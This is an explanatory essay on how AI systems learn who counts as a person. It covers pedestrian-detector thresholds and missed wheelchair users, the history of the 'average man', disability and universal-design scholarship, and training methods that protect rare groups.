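# Who Counts as a Person When AI Systems Learn the Category from Data

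## How a machine learns to recognise a person

Many automated systems act on a working idea of what a person is. A car's emergency braking depends on software that finds people in camera images. A banking app may check that a live customer is holding the phone, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its answers for somebody its developer calls "the user". Developers write down only part of this idea. Most of it comes from examples that people label or rate. A computer program then adjusts its settings until its output agrees with those labels or ratings. The resulting category fits people less reliably if they don't resemble the examples, such as people who use wheelchairs, or whose faces, speech or ways of communicating are rare in the data.

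In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) considered which disabled people each of the main kinds of AI system might fail. They suggested that a self-driving car might not identify a wheelchair user as something to avoid if its software had learned from no examples of wheelchair users, or might misjudge the speed of someone who moves in an unexpected way. They presented most of these failures as hypotheses that still needed systematic testing.

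The practical question is which people these systems recognise and which people they serve. Philosophers also ask what makes a being a person in the moral sense, with claims that others must respect, but a camera system has no bearing on that. Failing to detect a pedestrian matters because that pedestrian is as much a person as one the system detects.

### Labels in place of rules

A machine can learn to recognise people from labelled photographs, without a written definition of a person. Human annotators go through thousands of photographs, draw a rectangle around each person and attach the label "person". A programmer could instead try to write a rule, such as an upright shape of a certain height with a head above two legs, but it would fail for someone who is sitting, bending over a pram or standing behind a parked car, and every exception would need a further rule. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*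 (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, in which annotators had marked the position and posture of 194,909 pedestrians.

The program that learns from such pictures is a detector, a model that marks where objects of given classes appear in an image. During training, it draws rectangles on a photograph, and a second program measures how far these are from the annotators' rectangles. Each of the detector's very many adjustable values then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the detector can place rectangles on people in photographs that were not in the collection. It has learned a statistical link between patterns of pixels and a word that annotators used, rather than a definition of a person.

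### One image through a detector

A car's front camera captures a frame in which a woman in a wheelchair is waiting at the kerb, partly behind a van. The detector can assign only classes that its developers fixed beforehand, such as person, car and bicycle. It may produce thousands of candidate boxes for one frame, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains for cameras that help aircraft to land. The detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. A clean-up step removes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, and the software then discards any box that scores below a set threshold.

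Suppose the box around the woman scores 0.41 and the developer has set the threshold at 0.50. The software deletes the box, so she is not on the list of objects sent to the part of the car that decides about braking. The list also does not indicate that somebody may be at the kerb. She is a missed person, or in statistical language a false negative, meaning that a person is present but the system does not register one.

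A score of 0.41 means a 41 per cent chance that the box holds a person only if the detector is calibrated, so that 41 per cent of the boxes it scores at 0.41 do hold people. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a camera-equipped robot, explicitly does not assume this. A detector could give low scores to some unusual kind of pedestrian even if it identified them correctly nearly every time.

Developers still need a threshold, because a car that braked for every low-confidence detection would brake for shadows. O'Shea-Wheller (2026), in *ByteTraX*, notes that the scores of true and false detections overlap substantially in most models, so no threshold separates the two cleanly. Choosing one means deciding whether to accept more missed objects or more false alarms. *RipBench* (2026), a test of software that spots dangerous currents off beaches, tried several thresholds on a separate set of images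 and kept the one that scored best on a measure that penalises misses more heavily than false alarms. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) offers a way to set the threshold that limits how many objects the system misses.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many pedestrians a detector misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors over the same pedestrians and changed only the threshold. The figures below show the percentage of labelled pedestrians that each detector missed, for four of the eight.

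| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 7.2 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 60.6 |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 51.3 |
| F2DNet | 3.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |

At a threshold of 0.50, ALFNet missed 44 per cent of the pedestrians. Only 7 per cent had no matching box. The other 37 per cent had matching boxes, but the threshold removed them because their scores were too low. Some of those boxes may have matched by chance, since every guess counts at a threshold of zero. Cascade R-CNN lost far fewer people in this way because it gave most of them high scores.

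A car can also use information from earlier frames. *ByteTrack* (2021), a widely used method for following objects through video, keeps low-scoring boxes and checks whether any of them continues the path of an object it is already tracking. This can help the car keep track of a pedestrian whose score drops as she passes behind a van. It helps less with someone who scores 0.41 in every frame, because there is no earlier path for her boxes to continue.

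### Four places to be left out

A low score has earlier causes. A system can fail to recognise a person because of its label scheme, its sample of data, its training objective or its threshold.

A label scheme is the list of classes, and the rules for applying them, that annotators follow when marking training data. A scheme might have the classes "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", and define a pedestrian as someone on foot. An annotator must then either put the woman at the kerb in a class that does not fit her or leave her without a box. If she has no box, training treats her as background, like the pavement. A detector that correctly marks her is counted as wrong, and the next adjustment makes it less likely to mark her again. If the test images follow the same scheme, testing will not show that the detector misses her, because only labelled people can be counted as missed.

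Even an inclusive scheme doesn't help people who rarely appear in the pictures. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) examined a sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found that children aged three to nine made up 0.3 per cent of the faces, against 12 per cent of the real population. A sample can also leave out some groups of photographers. Guo and colleagues note that most models that name objects in photographs learned from pictures taken by sighted people, and that they often make more errors on pictures taken by blind people, which are more often blurred, poorly lit or unusually framed.

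Training adjusts a model to improve a quantity called the training objective, usually an error averaged over all examples. A group that supplies one example in a thousand has little effect on that average, so a model can do well on the objective while performing badly for that group. Guo and colleagues therefore expected that including disabled people in the data would not always be enough, and that a model might still disregard them as outliers.

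The threshold can affect some groups more than others, even though it is the same number for everyone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared pedestrians whose legs were straight and close together, as when someone stands waiting, with pedestrians in mid-stride or with bent knees. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed the standing group more often, by 4.6 percentage points at a threshold of zero and by 14.8 points at 0.50. The gap grew because the standing group already had lower scores, so the higher threshold removed many more of those pedestrians.

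The right fix depends on which of the four is at fault. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would put the woman at the kerb back on the list, but it would also cause more false alarms for everyone. It would not help a person the detector draws no box around.

### Counting the people a system misses

Recall is the share of the people present that a system finds. Precision is the share of the system's boxes that contain a person. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

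Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score from 0 to 100, called average precision (AP), which summarises how well a detector finds a class without false alarms. To compute it, they rank all the detector's boxes from most to least confident and recalculate precision and recall as they add each box. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the annotator's box enough. One common standard is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together.

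AP is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on any one threshold. But a car runs at one threshold, so AP is a poor guide to what happens on the road. *Zephyron* makes the general point that recall at the operating threshold measures something different. The woman who scored 0.41 can count as a success in a detector's AP even though its software deletes her box in use.

Both measures also pool everyone in a class. Suppose a test contains 990 people on foot and 10 in wheelchairs, and the detector finds 950 of those on foot and 4 of those in wheelchairs. Overall recall is 95.4 per cent, but recall for wheelchair users is 40 per cent, which nobody will know unless it is calculated separately. A subgroup audit is a test that reports a system's errors for each group of people.

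Such an audit needs test data with the groups labelled. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) supplies this for face detection by adding labels for ethnicity and sex to an existing collection of photographs. Two of the eight groups account for about 71 per cent of the collection. An audit also needs enough people in each group, which makes it hardest to carry out for rare groups, for whom it matters most. If a detector finds four out of ten people in a group, its true recall for that group could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12 to 74 per cent, so the 40 per cent in the example above is a warning of a possible problem but a very imprecise estimate.

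### Bodies, live humans and users

Recognising a person can also mean deciding, at a physical or online checkpoint, whether a live human is present and often whether it is the right one. A liveness check tests whether a real person, rather than a photo, mask or fake video, is in front of the camera. Face verification compares the face with a claimed identity. Other checks use behaviour. Guo and colleagues describe systems that use the time someone takes over a task to tell humans from bots, and warn that people who use screen readers or operate a computer through a single switch may be too slow to pass. Unlike a system that misses a pedestrian, one that makes this error does register something, but treats a genuine person as a fake.

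An assistant's "user" is a looser idea. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* defines a user as someone who uses one of the company's products or another firm's application built on its models. In the conversation format, "user" labels input from these people and is also a catch-all for other data the model should receive. When another firm's software connects to the model, the assistant cannot determine whether there is an end user apart from the developer. A user does not have to look or sound like a person, so an assistant seldom overlooks its user the way a detector overlooks a pedestrian. The risk is that it responds as if the user reads, writes and reasons the way most people do. That would be a typical-case assumption, a design choice that is right for the most common kind of person but is applied to everyone.

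Part of an assistant's idea of its user comes from an alignment document, a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI's is the *Model Spec*, last revised in August 2026 according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic's is a constitution for its Claude models, which Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* plays a crucial role in training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses. A model may still fall short of the aims in these documents. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover all the unusual cases that arise in real use, and that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

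The rest comes from examples, much as it does for a detector. In preference training, developers adjust a model towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. A rater compares two answers to the same request and picks one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, which predicts which answer raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score $r$, and in the standard version that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

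$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73 per cent. The developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model they started with. The raters' choices serve as training labels, as annotators' boxes do for a detector. If most raters like warm, roundabout answers, the reward model will score such answers highly, and the assistant will tend to give them even to a person who needs a short, literal one.

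## The average body in design and disability scholarship

The typical-case assumption is much older than machine learning. Since the nineteenth century, statisticians have described populations by their averages, and designers have used those averages to size clothes, seats and doorways. Disability scholars argue that the "normal" human behind this practice is a construction, a category that people invented at a particular time for particular purposes and that describes few real bodies. If they are right, a detector that learns "person" from common examples may repeat the same mistake.

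### Quetelet's average man

Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) was a Belgian astronomer and statistician. Astronomers of his time measured a star's position repeatedly and averaged the slightly different results. The errors formed a bell-shaped curve around the average. Davis (2016) recounts in *Disability, Normality, and Power* that Quetelet saw that the same method could describe human height and weight. He called an abstract person with the average of every human attribute in a country, moral as well as physical, *l'homme moyen*, the average man.

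Quetelet treated distance from the average as a fault, although a population has no true height in the way that a star has a true position, which a measurement can miss. He wrote that artists had found in this distance "ugliness in body as well as vice in morals". According to *Quetelet, the average man and medical knowledge*, his theory tied biological and social normality to how often a characteristic appears in a population, so a rare body would be abnormal simply because it is rare.

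Davis argues that the norm replaced the older notion of the ideal. The Greek painter Zeuxis is supposed to have painted Aphrodite by combining the best features of several women of Crotona. No living woman could match the result, and nobody expected one to. A norm, however, implies that most people do or should belong to it, which makes everyone else a deviant. As part of the evidence, Davis notes that "normal" took on its modern meaning in English around 1840, followed by "normality" in 1849, "norm" in about 1855 and "normalcy" in 1857. These dates are better evidence of when the words appeared than of when the idea did, since people can judge bodies against a common type without having a word for it.

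Davis also connects the norm with eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, renamed the astronomers' error curve the "normal distribution". He also ranked people in quartiles, so that high intelligence would count as superior rather than as an error. This history helps explain why many disability scholars distrust averages, but it does not discredit the mathematics. Davis overstates when he writes that all phenomena follow a bell curve, since incomes, for example, do not. Subgroup audits, which can reveal that a system fails disabled people, also rely on comparing averages.

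### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant in the United States Air Force, looked for the average man in a 1950 survey of the force's flying personnel. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) selected ten body measurements useful for making clothes. He counted a man as average on a measurement if the man's value was within about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the mean. Daniels acknowledged that any such band is arbitrary. His band included roughly the middle 25 to 30 per cent of men on most measurements, and for height it ran from about 174 to 178 centimetres. He then removed everyone outside the band, one measurement at a time.

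| Measurement | Men left | Men expected if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

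Daniels also gives the share of all 4,063 men who were average on each measurement, and the right-hand column comes from multiplying these shares together. More men remained after each step than this predicts, because a man of average height is more likely than others to have an average sleeve length, but nobody was left at the end. About a quarter of the men fall within each band, and ten quarters multiplied together make about one in a million. The zero therefore results mostly from combining many narrow bands, and Daniels expected much the same of almost any group of people.

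If the band were widened to cover the middle 90 per cent on each of ten unrelated measurements, about 35 per cent of people would fall within it on all ten. Daniels advised engineers to design for a range, and used doorways as an example. A door exactly as high as the average man is tall makes taller men stoop, while a door built for a man of six feet one inch lets 95 per cent of the airmen through upright.

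*A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) links Daniels's study to cockpits built around 1926 measurements and to a day on which seventeen aircraft crashed. Daniels mentions no crashes, although he does say that he could equally well have used measurements for cockpit layout. When Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeated his procedure with a slightly wider band, 3 of 6,068 American military personnel were average on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians were. All three were men, and no woman in the military sample remained in the average group beyond the sixth measurement. Men outnumbered women in that sample by about two to one, so the pooled average lay closer to the men's. A sample's make-up determines where its average falls, whether the sample is a table of chest sizes or a collection of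 street photographs.

A detector, however, learns a boundary between people and background rather than storing an average man, and it can place standing, seated and crouching figures on the same side. Daniels's result is a reason not to design for a single point, but it cannot predict whom a given detector will miss. The multiplication still applies to detectors. In the example with the wider band, 65 per cent of people are unusual in at least one of the ten respects, so a system that works only for people who are ordinary in every respect would fail most of the population.

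### The body that buildings assume

On 12 March 1990, disabled protesters left their wheelchairs and crutches at the foot of the United States Capitol and crawled up its steps to demand that Congress pass the Americans with Disabilities Act. Hamraie (2017), a historian of design, opens *Building Access* with this protest. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report on a workshop of disability scholars and AI developers, defines two common models of disability. The medical model places the problem in the individual, as an impairment, illness or disorder measured against a biomedical standard of the normal body. The social model places it in disabling environments, such as the Capitol steps, and in disabling attitudes.

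Whittaker and colleagues report the criticism that the social model can play down difficulties such as chronic pain, which accessible buildings do not relieve. The model's attention to the environment was also not new. According to Hamraie, rehabilitation experts had argued two decades earlier that inaccessible buildings kept disabled people out of work and public life, and they helped produce the first American accessibility standard. The activists of the 1970s agreed with them about the buildings, but held that disabled people knew more about disability than the professionals who studied them.

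The social model fits well when a detector misses a pedestrian, since another detector might find the same woman in the same wheelchair. Guo and colleagues adopt this model in their 2019 paper and reason that AI systems could reduce or increase disability depending on their design.

Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a scholar of literature and disability, supplied two terms for the relation between bodies and their surroundings. The "normate" is the privileged, unstigmatised body that passes for the universal human type. A "misfit" is a mismatch between a particular body and a particular environment. A wheelchair user misfits at a flight of steps and fits on a ramp, although her body is the same in both places. Garland-Thomson developed the idea of the misfit in a 2011 article, now online as *Misfits* (2020), and returned to it in *What Misfitting Makes* (2024).

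In *Universal Design Research as a New Materialist Practice*, Hamraie applies the term "normate" to architecture. Designers have long worked from a "normate template", such as Leonardo's drawing of a well-proportioned man in a circle and a square, or the standard average-sized figures in design handbooks. People who match the template rarely notice it, because doors and counters suit them. In *Building Access*, Hamraie adds that in the United States the imagined user was typically also white, middle-class and economically productive.

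### Seven principles and a learned category

Ronald Mace, a disabled American architect, introduced the term "universal design" in print in 1985. He wanted architects and product designers to make things usable by as many people as possible from the start, so that disabled people would not have to ask for alterations later. In 1997 the Center for Universal Design at North Carolina State University issued seven principles, which Hamraie reprints. Some of them suit systems that learn their categories from data, but others concern things that such systems lack.

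| Principle | What it asks for | Use with a learned category |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable use | A design useful to people with diverse abilities | A target: similar error rates for every group |
| Flexibility in use | Room for different preferences and abilities | Suits assistants and identity checks; a pedestrian has no settings to choose |
| Simple and intuitive use | Easy to understand, whatever the user's knowledge, language or concentration | Suits instructions and answers, not detectors |
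| Perceptible information | Information that reaches users whatever their senses | Suits instructions and answers; in detection the machine has to perceive the person |
| Tolerance for error | Little harm from accidental actions | Suits the surrounding system, such as a car that slows when unsure, if the principle also covers the machine's errors |
| Low physical effort | Comfortable use with little fatigue | Suits identity checks that ask for head movements, not detectors |
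| Size and space for approach and use | Enough room for any body size, posture or mobility | A target: developers have no dimension to adjust |

The last row shows the main difference between a building and a detector. An architect can specify a doorway 90 centimetres wide and know in advance that any narrower wheelchair will pass through. With a detector, training fixes the boundary of the category "person", and developers learn where it lies by testing the detector on people. The principles can guide the design of whatever surrounds a learned category, but for the category itself they supply only goals, and somebody has to measure whether the system meets them.

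The seven principles do not mention disabled people. Hamraie argues that this omission helped make universal design a synonym for good design in general, and asks who counts as "everyone" and how designers know. Under the full wording of the first principle, a design should also be "marketable". *Designing Collective Access* (Hamraie, 2013) proposes treating universal design as a collective project of access instead of a strategy aimed at individual consumers. The objection to a consumer strategy applies especially to pedestrian detectors, because a pedestrian is not the car's customer and cannot choose a competitor's product. Whittaker and colleagues make a similar observation about software that scores video job interviews, which the employer pays for, not the applicant.

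Improving the data carries its own risks. Universal design researchers collected body measurements to show how poorly the template fitted real people, although eugenicists had used the same techniques to rank human beings. Hamraie sees a real change of method in this work, in which researchers studied how bodies and environments interact. The developers of a more inclusive image collection face a related problem. They have to photograph disabled people and may have to classify them, and Whittaker and colleagues warn that this can increase surveillance and reduce privacy.

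### When needs conflict

Inclusive design begins with the people whom existing designs exclude, and allows different solutions for different people. Its supporters present it as an alternative to seeking one solution for everyone. *Universal Design in Practice* (2025), a guide from the architecture firm Perkins&Will, reports the criticism that universal design, applied simplistically, can produce "one-size-fits-none" results. The two approaches overlap in practice. The same guide illustrates its principles with a lounge that provides different seating for different people, including spaces for wheelchairs and wider seats for larger people. Hamraie doubts that either term has a consistent meaning across countries.

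Some needs conflict. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video meeting in which blind participants may want visual privacy while deaf participants want to see visual cues. No single camera setting is best for both. "Design for everyone" is therefore unachievable if it means one ideal arrangement, but the conflict is a much weaker objection to serving as many people as possible, because that aim allows compromise.

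Such conflicts are more serious when people have to share an AI system's output. A chat assistant answers each person separately, so it can give one user a short, literal reply and another a warmer one. Pedestrians can't adjust the settings of every passing car, so the same detector has to work for everyone on the street. Walkers and wheelchair users have no conflict there, because both want the car to detect them. The case is harder when an assistant refuses to identify the people in a photograph. Tang and colleagues point out that such limits can withhold information that blind users need, though they may protect the people in the picture. Letting each user choose a setting would not resolve this, because the people in the picture would have no say.

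Separate solutions can also create work for the people they are meant to help. A speech recogniser adapted to one person's voice usually needs recordings from that person. Tang and colleagues accept that such adaptation improves performance, but warn that relying heavily on it makes disabled users responsible for repairing a general system that should have served them better.

### Predictions from 2019

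Two groups of researchers applied these ideas to AI in 2019. Besides their concern about wheelchair users and self-driving cars, Guo and colleagues suggested that face analysis might work poorly for people with Down syndrome or a cleft lip, and for blind people who wear dark glasses or do not face the camera. They also suggested that writing analysis might misidentify the emotions of autistic people. They proposed benchmark datasets that include disabled people, and new training methods where existing ones fell short.

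Whittaker and colleagues made the same prediction about cars whose software had learned from no examples of wheelchair users, and extended it to people on scooters. They distrusted the obvious remedy of adding data, because disability covers a huge number of conditions, many invisible and some intermittent, which a few new categories in a dataset would not represent. They also argued that new data reinforces the norm at the center of a system's calculations and moves unusual people even further from it. "No amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem," they concluded, based partly on an informal test in which the design scholar Jutta Treviranus showed driving models footage of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards.

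The second argument is hard to reconcile with the first. If a system misses wheelchair users because its training data included none, adding pictures of them ought to help at least some of them. The second argument is easier to defend if it means that every added group has its own typical member. A detector trained on many wheelchair users, most of whom sit upright and roll forwards, may still do badly with someone who reclines or moves backwards. More data would then reduce the problem but not end it. In 2019 neither group had run experiments to test how much more data helps, and for whom.

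### "Cripping AI" and the limits of access

Seven years later, Tang and colleagues accept that developers have made progress on access, with more representative datasets and more disabled people involved in design, but argue that these efforts can leave the norm unchanged. A captioning program that deletes the repetitions from stuttered speech may produce a tidy transcript, but it still treats fluent speech as the standard everyone should meet. Some people who stutter want captions that keep the stutter.

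The word "crip" comes from "cripple", a slur that some disabled activists have reclaimed. To "crip" a technology is to expose the idea of normality built into it and redesign it around disabled people's experience. Tang and colleagues offer three tenets:

- **Expose disability politics.** Developers should examine how their own choices sort people into "disabled" and "non-disabled", instead of treating that division as a fact of nature.
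- **Honour cripistemologies.** This term joins "crip" to "epistemology", the theory of knowledge. It means that disabled people's knowledge should shape what a system does and what counts as a correct answer.
- **Respect crip labour.** Access takes continuing work, much of it by disabled people, and developers should ask whether a new system reduces that work or adds to it.

The second tenet affects a learned category most directly because it concerns the labels. Developers of sign language software have often trained and tested it on signing by interpreters, many of whom can hear. Yet in a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10 per cent could fully understand the interpreters on television, who usually followed Chinese grammar as they signed. A program that copied these interpreters perfectly could score well and still be hard for most deaf viewers to follow. In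 an English dataset of stuttered speech, annotators who stutter disagreed with the existing labels in more than 25 per cent of the clips. They paid attention to cues such as breathing and the speed of talking, which other annotators tended to overlook.

These findings support the claim that who labels the data can change what a category contains, but they do not establish how much a system improves when it learns from the revised labels. The evidence comes from signing, blindness and stuttering, where disabled people know things about the task that others do not. It is less clear what special knowledge an annotator needs to draw a box around a pedestrian in a wheelchair, although a wheelchair user might well think of street situations that a test should include.

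Tang and colleagues acknowledge that none of them is deaf, blind or a signer, though one has lived experience of stuttering. They also acknowledge that some disabled people do not want the word "crip" applied to them, and that a theory about disabled people in general can lose sight of individual lives. They present the tenets as a starting point, not a step-by-step method.

### From a constructed norm to a measured failure

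The history of the norm does not show that any particular system fails. Clothing sizes are a human invention too, and a size 12 coat still fits some people well. A developer who starts from a crude idea of the typical pedestrian could still build a detector that finds nearly everyone, perhaps because the training images happened to be varied. Even after consulting widely, a developer could produce a detector that misses people in wheelchairs at dusk.

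Theories about the average body can also mislead us about whom a detector will miss. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, YOLOv12-X more often missed pedestrians standing upright with their legs together, a posture about as close as a pedestrian can get to the design handbook's stock figure. No critique of the normate would have predicted this, because detectors rely on visual distinctions, which need not match the social distinctions that scholars study.

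The scholarship is more reliable when it examines choices people made. Historical and textual evidence can establish that design handbooks used average figures, that the seven principles omit disabled people, or that hearing interpreters supplied the reference signing for a dataset. Scholars can also identify groups that a test should include and ask whether those groups accept its definition of success. Only measurement can determine how many wheelchair users a detector misses at a given threshold, whether the labels or the data cause those misses, and whether a change has helped.

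In *The Three Praxes Framework*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of accessibility and found that theorising, building tools and studying social relationships mostly happened separately. Critiques of power rarely influenced the design of tools, and researchers who built tools to challenge a norm sometimes evaluated them by how well users conformed to it. The selection may exaggerate this separation, because the first author chose the 90 from 605 papers for their theoretical richness. Ten of the 605 came from UIST, a conference devoted to building new interfaces, and none of those ten were chosen.

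## Why training on averages neglects rare people

Training usually minimises an average error, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. If group $k$ supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the examples, and the model's error on that group is $R_k$, then

$$\text{average error} = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k$$

Suppose 99.7 per cent of the people in a set of street images are on foot and 0.3 per cent use a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or walker. A detector misses 2 per cent of the people on foot and 60 per cent of those with a mobility aid. Changing its settings would help it find slightly more people on foot but make it miss everyone with a mobility aid.

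| | Error, people on foot | Error, people with mobility aids | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.0% | 60% | 2.17% |
| After the change | 1.8% | 100% | 2.09% |

The average error falls, so training favours the change. With these shares, one percentage point of error among people on foot affects the average as much as 332 points among people with mobility aids. Even going from detecting everyone in the smaller group to missing all of them would raise the average by only 0.3 points.

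Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term "representation disparity" for a low average error combined with a high error for a small group. It can arise without any prejudice in the labels. The example applies only when the detector cannot improve for one group without getting worse for the other. If it could improve for both, the average error would fall further, and training would favour that.

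Real training also uses a graded penalty instead of a simple count of mistakes. The usual penalty is 0.7 when a model gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent, and 4.6 when it gives it 1 per cent. Confident failures therefore add more to the total penalty than the table suggests. This reduces the neglect, but each group's penalty still counts only in proportion to its share of the data.

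### Networks that can fit everyone

A large neural network may not have to trade rare examples against common ones during training, because it has enough adjustable values to fit them all. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to rare groups in this case. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They also tested networks on telling blond from dark hair in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

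After ordinary training, the networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly in every group. On new images they did well on average, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 60 per cent in the bird task and 41 per cent in the hair-colour task. A network can produce these results by using a shortcut, such as the background, for most images and memorising the few exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how a powerful network can fit its minority examples perfectly while still relying on the shortcut. The memorised exceptions then help little with a new image of a waterbird on land. A pedestrian detector might similarly rely on an upright outline and memorise the few wheelchair users in its training images.

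Worst-group training replaces the average with the error of whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \max_k R_k$$

In the street example, the change raises the worst group's error from 60 to 100 per cent, so this objective rules it out. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of those with high errors. Sagawa and colleagues combined this method with regularisation, which is any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large adjustable values. The figures below are percentages of new images classified correctly.

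| Training method | Birds: average | Birds: worst group | Hair: average | Hair: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, usual penalty | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Worst-group error, usual penalty | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Average error, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Worst-group error, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

With the usual penalty, worst-group training made no difference to accuracy on the hair-colour task, because a network that already fits every group has almost no training error left to reduce. The strong penalty stopped the network from fitting every group perfectly. Training on the average then reduced accuracy on the rare group, as in the street example, and accuracy on waterbirds on land fell to 36 per cent even in the training images. Worst-group training kept it at 97.5 per cent, and most of that accuracy carried over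 to new images. It lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point on each task.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, giving rare groups more weight by sampling every group equally often. This helped on both image tasks. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy for the worst group was 64.8 per cent, slightly below the 66.4 per cent with ordinary training. Worst-group training reached 77.7 per cent. All these remedies relied on researchers knowing which groups to protect and labelling every training example by group.

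### People who appear once

The smallest group in the bird experiment had 56 members, but some kinds of people appear in a dataset only once. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) concludes that a model has to memorise such rare examples to come close to the best achievable accuracy, although textbooks usually treat memorisation as a fault. A model has memorised an example if it labels it correctly after training on it but would probably have got it wrong if the example had been left out.

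Feldman considers data made up of many subpopulations, a few common and many rare. Suppose one example in a dataset of 50,000 shows a kind of person who appears nowhere else in it. That kind may make up about one in 50,000 of the population, in which case learning from the example will help the model with similar people later. Or it may be so rare that no similar person is ever likely to appear. We can't tell from one example which is true, so a model that ignores all such examples also loses the useful ones.

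A learner that does not fit rare examples can lose a lot of accuracy. Feldman illustrates this with 50,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit these has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

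The result holds only when the correct label is hard to work out from the rest of the data and learning one example helps with others of the same kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how closely such settings resemble typical datasets. A detector that has seen many people on benches and bicycles may not need to memorise its only picture of a woman in a wheelchair, because it can already recognise much of her. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

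Where the conditions hold, anything that limits memorisation reduces accuracy. Feldman uses this to explain why compressing a model, or protecting the privacy of people in its data, can harm rare groups most. Cleaning the data carries a similar risk. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that a training program cannot statistically distinguish a mislabelled example from a useful example of a rare subpopulation. A developer who deletes the pictures that are hardest for a model to learn may therefore delete pictures of some of the most unusual people.

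Preventing a perfect fit was part of the solution in the bird experiment, but there Sagawa and colleagues gave the training program labels identifying the rare group, and the group had enough examples to show what they had in common. With only one example and no group label, nothing makes a program that fits less closely keep the example that matters.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model also has to give an answer about people unlike any in its data. Ideally its confidence would be low, so that the rest of the system could respond with caution. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a widely used type, are almost always highly confident when an input is far enough from the training data. These networks consist of simple units that pass positive numbers on unchanged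 and turn negative ones into zero, so the function a network computes is made of many flat pieces joined at their edges.

Beyond the last edge, the score for each class follows a straight line for ever. If an input moves a distance $t$ away from the data in a fixed direction, the score for class $c$ eventually becomes

$$s_c(t) = v_c t + a_c$$

where $v_c$ and $a_c$ are constants. Unless two slopes happen to be equal, the gap between the top two scores keeps growing, and confidence depends on that gap. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88 per cent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. No training example lies out there to correct the slopes. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that the network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so its answers look just as fluent.

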